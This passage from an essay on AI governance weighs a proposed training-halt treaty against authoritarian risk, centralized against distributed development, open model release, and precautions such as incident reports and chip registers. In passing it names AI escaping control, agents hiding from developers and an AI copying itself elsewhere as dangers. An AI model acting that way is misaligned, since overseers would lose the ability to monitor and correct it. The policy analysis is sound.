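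Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the present path. They have a point, because a race to superintelligence could give its winner far more power than any treaty inspector would have. But their treaty would let governments keep using existing AI, which may already be good enough to read everyone's messages and report critics to the police. Limits on new training wouldn't prevent that, so the treaty would also need limits on how governments use existing AI.

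How much centralization is reasonable depends on the level of AI and on whether anyone can control it. If the main danger is a person using obedient human-level AI to seize power, it is safer for many rivals to have similar systems. But each additional developer adds to the risk if the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control. Ten independent developers, each with a 5% chance of permanently losing control, would together have about a 40% chance of at least one failure. A single developer would have a 5% chance, but if it kept control of its AI, it might rule everyone else.

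This conflict is clearest for models that anyone can download. Publishing a model lets small companies and universities study its faults and compete with large companies, but the developer can no longer switch it off. That trade-off may favour publishing a modest system and count strongly against publishing a superintelligence, so a policy suited to one level could be disastrous at the other.

### What both sides support

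There is more agreement about precautions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by writers from both sides published in November 2025, says that companies should be more open, that audits and incident reports are useful, and that governments need the expertise to follow what AI can do. It also says that AI should not control critical systems and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

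Each side can support these measures for its own reasons. Incident reports help people worried about failing power grids find common faults, and help people worried about superintelligence notice when agents start hiding from their developers. Better protection of model files makes it harder for criminals to write malicious software and for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. Protecting employees from losing their jobs for reporting dangers is useful at any level of AI.

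Measures that prepare for a later halt are more controversial. A public register of large collections of AI chips would help governments check which companies are training large models. It would also be an early step towards MIRI's treaty, which Scher and colleagues propose building up to in stages. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near might accept a register as a modest precaution, while someone who mainly fears central control might oppose it because it would make later restrictions easier to enforce. But waiting would allow more chips to spread to more places, which would make a halt harder to verify if governments ever decided they needed one.
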